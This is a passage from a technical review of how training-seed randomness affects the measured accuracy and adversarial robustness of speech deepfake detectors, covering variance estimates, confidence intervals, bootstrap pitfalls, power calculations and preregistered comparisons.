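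The spread between seeds can also differ greatly between studies of the same kind of detector. For XLSR-AASIST on 2021 LA, Zhao and colleagues measured a mean EER of 3.93% with a standard deviation of 3.02 points, while Alavi measured 1.58% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Since the architecture is the same, the difference probably comes from the training schedule, the audio processing or the choice of checkpoint. The standard deviation therefore depends on the full setup and may not apply to another study's version of the detector.

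Beheshti and colleagues found little variation between seeds with a frozen XLS-R. Over three seeds, their detector's EER averaged 4.81% across five test corpora, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points (0.21 when dividing by $n-1$). On In-the-Wild alone, the EER ranged from 4.58% to 5.37%. This may be because a frozen encoder provides the same features in every training run.

The number of trained weights is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Beheshti and colleagues trained 1.34 million weights, but the least stable LCNN in Wang and Yamagishi's study had only about 190,000. A fair test would train the same head both with the encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned, using several seeds for each.

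### Rankings that reverse

In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the training objective makes detectors generalize better. They trained AASIST3, a later version of AASIST, on ASVspoof 5 with an XLSR-53 encoder. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with seven alternatives and trained each of the eight objectives with three seeds, giving 24 detectors.

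One alternative adds a penalty based on the mean squared difference between the features of two altered copies of the same recording. With seed 1, its mean EER over five corpora was 30.7%, compared with 34.9% for cross-entropy, a relative improvement of 12%. With seed 2, its mean EER was 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs.

The 27-point gap between the two runs is mostly due to the seed, since the penalty can explain little of it. Lysikova and colleagues gave the penalty so little weight that they treat the method as nearly a repeat of cross-entropy training. A related penalty in the same study was 160 times as strong.

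Using the same seed for every method, as Kawa and colleagues did, does not remove the effect of chance from the comparison, because even a small change to the objective can change the course of training. With seed 2, cross-entropy had a mean EER of about 35%, while a nearly identical objective had 57.5%.

Averaging over corpora can hide variation between seeds. The five-corpus means of the three cross-entropy detectors had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but on ASVspoof 5 alone it was 9.0 points. A detector that did worse on one corpus happened to do better on others. Averaging does not explain Beheshti and colleagues' low figure, because the spread was also small on each corpus.

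Four of the 24 detectors collapsed, producing almost the same output for every recording. All four used objectives that trained normally with another seed. Three of the four collapses occurred with seed 3, so the objective may not have been the cause.

These detectors were much less accurate than most in the literature. Lysikova and colleagues trained them for only four passes through the data, and longer training might reduce the spread. The size of the effect may not carry over to a well-trained detector, but the study shows how a single run can produce a false improvement.

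Laakkonen and colleagues' comparison of training methods has a similar weakness. They proposed meta-learning, which divides the spoofing systems into groups and favours updates that also help on a group left out of the current step. On In-the-Wild, it lowered the EER of the two-million-weight LoRA detector from 13.15% to 9.61%. But the five runs of the ordinary recipe in the table above averaged 10.22%, and one reached 7.24%, so most of the apparent gain on that corpus could be due to the seed.

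Laakkonen and colleagues' results on ASVspoof 5 are more convincing because meta-learning lowered the EER for all four LoRA sizes, by 4.0 to 12.6 points. However, they did not measure how much results varied between seeds on ASVspoof 5 or repeat the meta-learning runs with other seeds.

Many ASVspoof studies nonetheless report only one seed, as Zhao and colleagues note, and Lysikova and colleagues say the same of studies of training objectives. Spoof-SUPERB, Ali and colleagues' comparison of 20 frozen encoders, also has one run per encoder. The 29-point gap in mean EER between XLS-R and a plain spectrogram is probably too large for the seed to explain. It is less clear whether the seed could explain the 2.1-point gap between XLS-R and UniSpeech-SAT. That gap is large compared with the spread between seeds that Beheshti and colleagues measured for a frozen XLS-R, but their detector had a different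 head and used only four of the encoder's layers.

### Is the spread larger under attack?

Alavi's five copies of the standard XLSR-AASIST let us compare the spread in results from the same detectors with and without an attack. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Alavi's figures.

| Test | Mean EER | Seed standard deviation | Standard deviation relative to the mean | Standard deviation of the separation |
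|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 LA, clean | 0.49% | 0.1 points | 20% | 0.14 |
| 2021 LA, clean | 1.58% | 0.1 points | 6% | 0.05 |
| In-the-Wild, clean | 11.00% | 1.4 points | 13% | 0.15 |
| 2019 LA, Malafide | 13.99% | 4.1 points | 29% | 0.37 |

On 2019 LA, the attack made the standard deviation about forty times larger. Alavi rounded the standard deviations to one decimal place, so the clean value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 points, which puts the factor between 27 and 83.

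The absolute spread matters when comparing defences. If EERs follow a normal distribution, two detectors trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations. That is about 0.1 points on clean 2019 LA recordings and 4.6 points under Malafide. If a new defence lowers the EER under Malafide by 4 points in a single run, the seed alone could easily explain the drop.

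The forty-fold increase overstates how much less stable detectors become under attack, because an EER near zero has little room to vary. Relative to the mean, the spread rose only from about 20% to 29%. Because of rounding, the clean figure could be anywhere from 10% to 31%, so the relative spread may not have risen at all.

The normal model from the worked example, in which the EER is $\Phi(-d/2)$ for mean scores $d$ standard deviations apart, offers another way to compare the two. A small spread $s_d$ in this separation produces a spread in EER of about

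$$s\approx\tfrac12\,\varphi(d/2)\,s_d,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The density is 0.014 at an EER of 0.49% and 0.22 at 14%. The same variation in separation therefore has about 16 times as much effect on the EER under attack. The remaining factor of 2.6 would reflect greater variation in the separation itself, or anything from 1.7 to 5.3 after allowing for rounding.

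The comparison with In-the-Wild also suggests that a high mean EER does not fully explain the spread between seeds under Malafide. The mean EER on clean In-the-Wild recordings was nearly as high as under Malafide, but the spread was only a third as large. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two tests use different recordings.

The spread between seeds grew less under attack in Alavi's twelve versions trained on filtered speech. Their standard deviations on 2019 LA ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points on clean speech and from 1.4 to 4.9 points under attack, with each version's increasing by a factor of about 3 to 12. Relative to the mean, the spread averaged 41% on clean speech and 43% under attack, and it was lower under attack in four of the twelve versions. The forty-fold increase for the standard detector is therefore partly due to how little its results varied on clean speech.

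### Possible causes of the attacked spread

Detectors trained with different seeds may rely on different features of the speech, some of which are easier for a filter to remove. Two detectors could then have the same clean EER but differ in robustness. This explanation is plausible, but Alavi did not compare the features that the copies used.

The attack's own randomness is another candidate. Alavi attacked each detector only once with each filter length, and the searches had not fully converged. If the detector and the attack contribute independently, the observed variance is

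$$s^2=s_{\text{detector}}^2+s_{\text{attack}}^2.$$

If variation in the attack accounted for half of the variance behind the 4.1-point spread, the attack's results on a single detector would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Repeating the attack on that detector with different starting filters would show whether the results vary that much.

The choice of checkpoint may also contribute to the differences between seeds. In the study of ASVspoof 5 development data, the usual rule selected epoch 6.7 on average over three seeds of the standard detector, so the selected epoch varied between seeds. Earlier checkpoints were much more robust in that study, so some of the differences between seeds could come from training length. Testing every copy at the same epoch would help separate the effect of the seed from that of training length.

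The choice of test recordings is unlikely to explain the 4.1-point variation between seeds. All five copies were tested on the same recordings, and the standard error from sampling those recordings is only about 0.27 points.

A brief search found no studies that repeat PGD attacks, which add noise to the audio, on self-supervised deepfake detectors across several training seeds. Mousavi and colleagues report results over three seeds, but for other speech tasks.

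The spread in results between training seeds could differ between PGD and Malafide, because lucky and unlucky PGD searches partly cancel out over thousands of recordings, while a poor Malafide search affects every fake in the test. But if the seed changes which features a detector relies on, the spread could be large under both attacks. Running PGD several times on each of five copies of one detector, trained with different seeds, would measure how much results vary with the seed and how much they vary between runs of the attack.

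## How many seeds a conclusion about robustness needs

Showing that one released detector is robust requires strong attacks and enough test recordings, since the claim is about a single set of weights. A claim that a training method makes detectors robust covers every detector the method could produce, so it also requires testing several detectors trained with different seeds. Five seeds per method can be enough to detect a large difference in error under attack, but a difference of two percentage points can take more than 60 seeds per method to detect.

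### One detector or a training method

A downloaded detector has fixed weights, so variation between training runs adds no uncertainty about its robustness. It is still uncertain how well the test recordings represent other speech and whether a better attack exists. In Alavi's tests on ASVspoof 2019 LA, an EER of 14% has a standard error of 0.27 points from the choice of recordings, so a 95% interval extends about half a point either way. Kayhan and Yan measured 25.0% for AASIST under their adaptive attack on only 240 recordings, for which the same formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about 19.5% to 30.5%. Testing on more recordings would narrow the interval but would not make up for a weak attack.

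For a training method, the detectors themselves are the sample. Alavi's five standard detectors had a mean EER of 14.0% under Malafide, with a seed standard deviation of 4.1 points. If EERs follow a normal distribution, a sixth detector from the same recipe should have an EER within

$$14.0\pm2.78\times4.1\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}$$

with 95% probability, which means anywhere from 1.5% to 26.5%. Testing the first five on more recordings would hardly narrow this range. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, makes the same point about its own test: 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

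A significance test can therefore correctly show that two detectors differ without showing which training method is better. The test that Wang and Yamagishi used for spoofing detectors depends only on the two EERs and the number of test recordings. With it, they found significant differences between detectors produced by training the same model with different seeds.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

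The standard error of a mean measures how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds. If the results from $n$ seeds have standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

Alavi compared the standard detector with one trained on worst-case filters, using five seeds for each. Under Malafide on 2019 LA, the EERs were 14.0 ± 4.1% and 6.9 ± 3.0%, where the second number is the seed standard deviation. The two standard errors are $4.1/\sqrt5=1.8$ and $3.0/\sqrt5=1.3$ points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

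$$\sqrt{\frac{4.1^2}{5}+\frac{3.0^2}{5}}\approx2.3.$$

With so few runs, the standard deviations are uncertain. The t-distribution allows for this by using a multiplier of 2.31 for ten runs in two groups, instead of the 1.96 used when the standard deviations are known. The difference is −7.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −12.3 to −1.8. Welch's version, which does not assume that both methods have the same spread, gives −12.4 to −1.7.

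The data therefore support an improvement, but its size could be anywhere from under 2 points to over 12. Separate intervals for the two methods would be misleading because they overlap (8.9% to 19.1% and 3.2% to 10.6%), even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

### Pairing by seed

Researchers often train both methods with the same list of seeds and subtract the results seed by seed. The standard error then comes from the spread of these differences, $s_d/\sqrt n$. If the two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their results have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, then

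$$s_d^2=s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2.$$

Pairing helps when a seed that raises one method's score also tends to raise the other's, because subtracting the scores then removes the shared effect. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between two policies' results in an economic simulation over 22 seeds. For one measure of inequality, the interval for the policy's effect was −0.097 to 0.018 with independent runs and −0.052 to −0.027 with paired ones. Sharma also notes that pairing is less efficient than independent runs when the correlation is negative.

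The next table applies the formula to the example above, with five pairs and a t-multiplier of 2.78.

| Correlation across seeds | Standard deviation of the differences | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.2 | −14.7 to 0.6 |
| 0 | 5.1 | −13.4 to −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | −11.6 to −2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | −9.5 to −4.7 |

If the paired results are uncorrelated, the paired interval is slightly wider than the unpaired one, because five differences give less information about the spread than ten separate results. In this example, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3.

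Deepfake detectors may not show such a correlation. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* lists the EERs of four LCNN versions for the same six seeds. The correlations between versions, calculated from those figures, range from −0.61 to 0.47 and average about 0.05. Six seeds give only a rough estimate, but I see no sign of the strong correlations in Sharma's simulation.

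Pairing also barely reduces the variance of the difference between two methods when one varies much more than the other. In Lysikova and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across seeds of the mean EER over five corpora was 0.2 points for cross-entropy and 14.0 points for a nearly identical objective. Even a perfect correlation between the two would have reduced the variance of their difference by only about 3%.

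A correlation may be weak because the same seed does not always fix the same random choices. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), an image classification study, methods with the same seed share their initial weights and data order. If one method draws extra random numbers during training, for example to create filters, later random choices such as dropout can differ unless the program uses a separate generator for each purpose.

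### Why bootstrap intervals from five seeds are too narrow

For the 7.1-point difference, Alavi reports a paired bootstrap interval of −10.2 to −4.5, about half as wide as the unpaired t-interval. It is narrower partly because of the bootstrap itself and perhaps partly because of pairing.

A simple bootstrap draws five differences at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. It does not assume a normal distribution, but it treats the five observed differences as if they were the whole population. This causes two errors:

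- The spread of five values around their own mean is on average smaller than their spread around the true mean. The bootstrap does not correct for this, which shrinks the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{4/5}$, or 0.89.
- The interval extends only about 1.96 standard errors either way, whereas the t-distribution requires 2.78 for five differences.

Together, these make the interval about 63% as wide as a paired t-interval. Alavi used a bootstrap that adjusts for bias and skew, but warns that its intervals still tend to be too narrow with five seeds. If the 63% ratio applies to this bootstrap too, the matching t-interval would be about −11.6 to −2.6, which excludes zero, so the conclusion would still hold.

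The problem shrinks as the number of seeds grows. The middle columns of the table give the distance from the mean difference to the end of the interval, in standard deviations of the paired differences. The bootstrap figures are approximate.

| Seeds | t-interval | Simple bootstrap | Bootstrap width relative to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 82% |
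| 20 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 91% |

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often comparisons based on few runs give false positives in reinforcement learning. They repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a significant difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. Welch's t-test came closer to 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

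*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) nevertheless proposes a protocol based on the paired bootstrap for about three seeds, because many researchers cannot run more. With so few seeds, a simple bootstrap would be unsafe as the only test. Its 95% interval would run from the smallest of the three differences to the largest, so it would exclude zero whenever all three had the same sign. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

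### Small differences need many seeds

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two methods needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per method, where $s$ is the seed standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the true difference. For a standard deviation of 4 points, close to Alavi's figure for the standard detector under attack, and a difference of 2 points, this gives 63. Allowing for the uncertainty in $s$ raises it to 64.

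| True difference | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 6 |
| 4 points | 17 |
| 2 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 253 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. Pairing runs can reduce that number if their results are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, 34 pairs would be enough to detect the 2-point difference.

Researchers rarely know $s$, the standard deviation of the paired differences, beforehand. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it from a pilot with about ten seeds, then doing a power calculation for the smallest improvement worth finding. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a five-run pilot that happened to underestimate the standard deviation by 40% would have led to 7 runs per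 method instead of the 17 needed.

Experiments with five seeds can show a difference between methods that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In one comparison by Colas and colleagues, two sets of five runs of the same algorithm differed with a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

Too few seeds can also hide a real improvement, as happened in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026), which trained image models on computer-generated scenes chosen to cause large errors. On one task, the method had a mean worst-case error of 27°, compared with 43° for ordinary training. But one of its five runs failed badly, with an error of 44°, and the difference was not significant ($p=0.056$), which many readers would have taken as evidence of no improvement. In a replication with 15 seeds,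 the ratio between the two errors was almost the same, and $p$ was at most 0.002 against every alternative. Nugent and Deng estimated that the original test had a power of only about 0.3.

A sign test is a simpler check that ignores the size of the differences and counts how many seeds favour each method. If the methods were equally good, each seed would be like a coin toss. Five wins in five have a two-sided p-value of

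$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx0.06,$$

so a sign test with five seeds can never reach the 5% level, however large the improvement. With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. Six wins in six give 0.03, and nine in ten give 0.02. The test makes few assumptions, but it cannot distinguish a gain of 0.1 points from one of 10.

### Two preregistered studies

Alavi's comparison of worst-case and random filters is a good example of how to deal with seed variation. Alavi preregistered two studies, fixing the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. The code also locked the test sets and logged each access.

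The first study compared the version of each method that did best on validation data. The energy limit was 4 for worst-case filters and 1 for random filters. Both used the consistency term and seeds 0 to 4. The main outcome was the average of four EERs: under Malafide on 2019 LA, on 2021 LA, on speech compressed with unseen codecs, and on clean In-the-Wild recordings.

Worst-case filters did slightly worse, averaging 6.77% compared with 5.86% for random filters, a difference of +0.91 points (interval −0.71 to +1.51). Under attack alone, the two methods were almost equal, at 6.9% and 6.7%. Worst-case filters also failed a second preregistered test, which required them to do no worse on clean In-the-Wild speech. Their EER there was 1.85 points higher.

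Worst-case training did better with the smaller energy limits of 0.25 and 1 on every test set. The validation attack used fakes from the same systems as the training data, which may be why a limit of 4 did best against it. But Alavi noticed this pattern only after seeing the test results, and with several settings to compare, some pattern like this could easily appear by chance.

Alavi therefore preregistered a second study that used the same two limits for both methods and trained new detectors with seeds 5 to 9. The main test was a Malafide attack on In-the-Wild, which was new to all the detectors. This time, worst-case filters performed clearly better.

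| Malafide on In-the-Wild | Worst-case minus random filters | Bootstrap interval | Seeds favouring worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten seeds | −8.02 | −10.57 to −4.78 | 9 of 10 |
| New seeds only | −7.06 | −8.52 to −5.60 | 5 of 5 |
| Energy limit 0.25 | −8.34 | −12.93 to −5.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Energy limit 1 | −7.69 | −11.55 to −3.92 | 9 of 10 |

The new seeds provide the cleanest evidence because their detectors were not used to choose the energy limits. Widening their interval by the ratio for five seeds gives about −9.4 to −4.7, which is still far from zero. For all ten seeds, the same correction gives about −11.5 to −4.5.

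On 2019 LA, the difference under attack with the new seeds was only −1.08 points, with an interval of −2.62 to +0.02. The second study therefore supports an advantage on In-the-Wild but not on the training corpus.

An even larger gain in the same paper has weaker support. Worst-case filters lowered the EER on attacked In-the-Wild speech by 9.5 points compared with the standard detector, but Alavi had not preregistered this comparison and ran it on only five seeds. The EER was lower on four of the five, and a t-test gave $p=0.13$. If the test was paired, the differences had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in EER runs from about −23 to +4 points. The 8-point gain over random filters is much more reliable, because the standard deviation was only about 5 points and there were twice as many seeds.

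The harm from noise training on In-the-Wild is similarly uncertain. The noise-trained detector's EER under Malafide was 7.7 points above the standard detector's, with a bootstrap interval of 1.0 to 14.3. The same correction would widen that interval to about −3 to 18, so noise training may not be harmful. The evidence that noise training does worse than training with worst-case filters is stronger. The difference was 17.1 points, with a corrected interval of about 8 to 26, and noise training did worse in all five seeds.

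### Best runs and multiple comparisons

Reporting only the best of several runs introduces a bias that grows with the number of runs and the spread between them. If results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the best of five runs is on average 4.7 points below the mean, and the best of ten is 6.2 points below. The best of five attacked detectors would therefore typically appear almost 5 points better than a single run of an equally good method.

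Some papers don't make clear how a reported figure summarizes several runs. *Bridging the Spoof Gap* (2023) notes that spoofing detectors' results vary between seeds, then gives "an average of the best results" from experiments with three seeds. This could mean the best checkpoint of each run or the best results across runs. Wang and Yamagishi's abstract gives only the lowest EER from six runs, but their paper lists all six.

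Choosing the best run is reasonable when the aim is to release one good detector. The choice has to use development data, and the reported EER has to be measured on other recordings with a newly computed attack. The result describes that detector, not the method that produced it.

Comparing many methods creates a similar problem. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. The Holm correction is less strict because it divides the significance level by 20 only for the smallest p-value, then by 19 for the next smallest, and so on until a comparison fails. Wang and Yamagishi used the Holm correction in their tests and again in a later study of detectors with self-supervised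 encoders, *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created* (2022).

Such corrections increase the number of seeds needed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the Holm correction within groups of related comparisons, the largest of which has 150. In a group of that size, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0003 to be significant. A sign test on training seeds needs at least 13 seeds to reach this level, even if every seed favours the same method. Naming one main comparison in advance, as Alavi did, avoids most of this increase.

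### Can researchers afford more seeds?

Training a large detector dozens of times is feasible for many laboratories with Alavi's shortened recipe. Ten passes through the data take about 44 minutes for the standard detector and 69 minutes for worst-case filters on one A100 GPU, so training 64 detectors with each method would take about 120 GPU-hours, not counting validation or attacks. The original 100-pass schedule would take about ten times as long, which fewer laboratories could manage.

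Training only a detection head on a frozen encoder takes less compute and may also reduce the spread across seeds. In Lysikova and colleagues' experiments with four existing detectors, training only the head brought the results of different objectives closer together than full fine-tuning did. For one detector, the gap between the best and worst objectives shrank from 12.5 points to 0.8, but the spread across seeds was not measured. Repeating one head-only run still changed its mean EER by 1.1 points. A white-box attack needs gradients through the whole encoder even when it is frozen, so freezing it saves less time in testing than in training. A method that works with a frozen encoder may not work with a fine-tuned one.

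Researchers can also compare fewer methods, with more seeds for each. The 24 runs that Lysikova and colleagues spread over eight objectives would cover two objectives with 12 seeds each. Increasing the number of seeds per method from three to 12 lowers the difference that an unpaired t-test can detect with 80% power from about 3.1 to 1.2 standard deviations across seeds. A broad search with few seeds is still useful for finding candidates, provided that researchers retest the most promising one with new seeds.

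Publishing the result for every seed takes little effort and lets others reuse runs that needed a lot of compute. Wang and Yamagishi list all their EERs but sort them from lowest to highest, so readers cannot tell from the table which EERs came from the same seed. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* lists its EERs in seed order, which made it possible to calculate the correlations above. Releasing the trained detectors is even more useful for research on robustness. Wang and Yamagishi released all of theirs, so other researchers can test every seed against attacks developed after training.
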